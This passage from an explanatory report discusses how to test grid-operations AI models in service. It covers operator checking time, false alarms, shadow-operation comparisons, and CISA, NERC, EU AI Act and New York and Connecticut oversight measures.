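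The pilot had one participant, so it demonstrates the method but can't show how operators in general respond to such a tool. A larger experiment could give each operator similar problems with and without the model, in random order, and include some wrong recommendations. This would measure how often operators follow good advice and catch bad advice. These experiments belong in a training simulator, where a wrong action does no harm. They probably overstate the share of errors operators would catch in service, because participants may expect mistakes, whereas operators in a control room might see only one in several months.

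False alarms also create work for staff. The security classifier in the earlier example raised 390 alarms over 10,000 operating points, and only 95 were correct. If each point is a five-minute interval, that is about 11 alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend nearly an hour a day on them, most of it on false alarms. If staff began to ignore half of the correct alarms and half of the false ones, recall in practice would fall from 95% to about 48%, but the classifier's own score would stay the same. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors, and it advises owners to compare the expected number of false positives with the base rate of real events.

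Operators also need time to check the advice. Suppose a recommendation takes 30 seconds to appear, an operator needs three minutes to check it, and switching takes another minute, so that one overload is resolved in four and a half minutes. If three lines overload at once and one person checks the recommendations in turn, the third overload is resolved after ten and a half minutes. An operator under that pressure may approve recommendations without checking them, so human approval would provide little protection when it is most needed. Experiments should therefore include several simultaneous problems.

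Long use of the model can weaken the skills staff need for the fallback. CISA recommends that staff keep practising without the model and learn to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading. A control room could run some training shifts with the model turned off and record how long staff take to carry out the fallback. If that time rose from 6 minutes to 10, staff would have only 5 minutes to begin the fallback during the 15-minute overload in the earlier example.

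### Results before and after deployment

The most direct evidence on whether test scores predict deployed performance would be a comparison of the same model's score before deployment with its results in service. NESO's solar forecasts and ERCOT's forecasting tools are documented uses, but the published figures described earlier don't allow that comparison. Two cases are also too few to establish how rare such comparisons are in the industry.

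An operator can produce a useful pair of results by keeping the old method in shadow operation after the new one takes over. The table shows possible results for two hypothetical forecasting models.

| Model | Offline MAPE | MAPE in shadow operation | MAPE after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Old | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |

The new model's error rises by a fifth when it moves from stored to live data, while the old model's doesn't change. This suggests the new model depends on measurements that arrive late. After the operator switches to the new model, both models' errors rise by about a fifth, so the likely cause is something that affects both, such as weather that makes demand harder to forecast. A response to the new forecasts could also be the cause, because it would change the demand the operator uses to score both models.

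The operator would also need to report what it did with the model's output. For a solar forecast, that means the reserve held before and after the switch to the model, the cost of that reserve, and how often it ran short. For automatic voltage control, it means voltage violations, network losses and the number of equipment operations.

### Rules and guidance

CISA's guidance covers much more than accuracy. Besides staged testing and fallback thresholds, it recommends that owners log the inputs and outputs of AI components and keep a human in the loop for critical actions. It advises particular caution with models that control equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

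One example in the guidance is a fictional model that predicts generator failures. Its measures of success are a 25% reduction in downtime, a 15% reduction in maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. These measure deployed performance, not the model's prediction error. The recommended logs would also help with the lack of audit trails that Wilden's expert described. But the guidance is voluntary, and CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly address ordinary IT systems.

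NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is advisory too. NERC sets binding requirements through its reliability standards, which apply to a grid operator whether or not it uses a learned model. An operator that breaches a limit therefore can't use the model's test score as an excuse.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further because it is law. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned protection relay would probably qualify, but a demand forecast that affects only costs probably would not. The status of a security classifier that advises staff is less clear.

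The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but it also requires other kinds of evidence. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. They must also build in automatic logging, make the system robust to errors, and monitor it after sale. They must design human oversight to account for people's tendency to over-rely on the output. If a system keeps learning in use, they must address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act doesn't set a minimum recall or a maximum failure rate for a grid model. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category.

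As a first step, New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to order twice-yearly reports on utilities' use of AI, with the first due within 60 days (WXXI News, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). The review covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Commission staff named failure or misconfiguration of AI systems in critical infrastructure as a new category of risk.

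The New York reports will cover how utilities use AI and which types they use, but WXXI News mentions no requirement for utilities to show that a model works well in service. The commission plans to use the information to decide what regulations are needed. The order may not cover many of the models that matter most for the transmission grid, because a separate organisation, NYISO, runs that grid.

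Connecticut may follow. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned its utility regulator for an inquiry. They want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the protocols for its use. Information on human oversight would go beyond accuracy, but describing who approves a model's output provides weaker evidence than measuring how often that person catches its mistakes.
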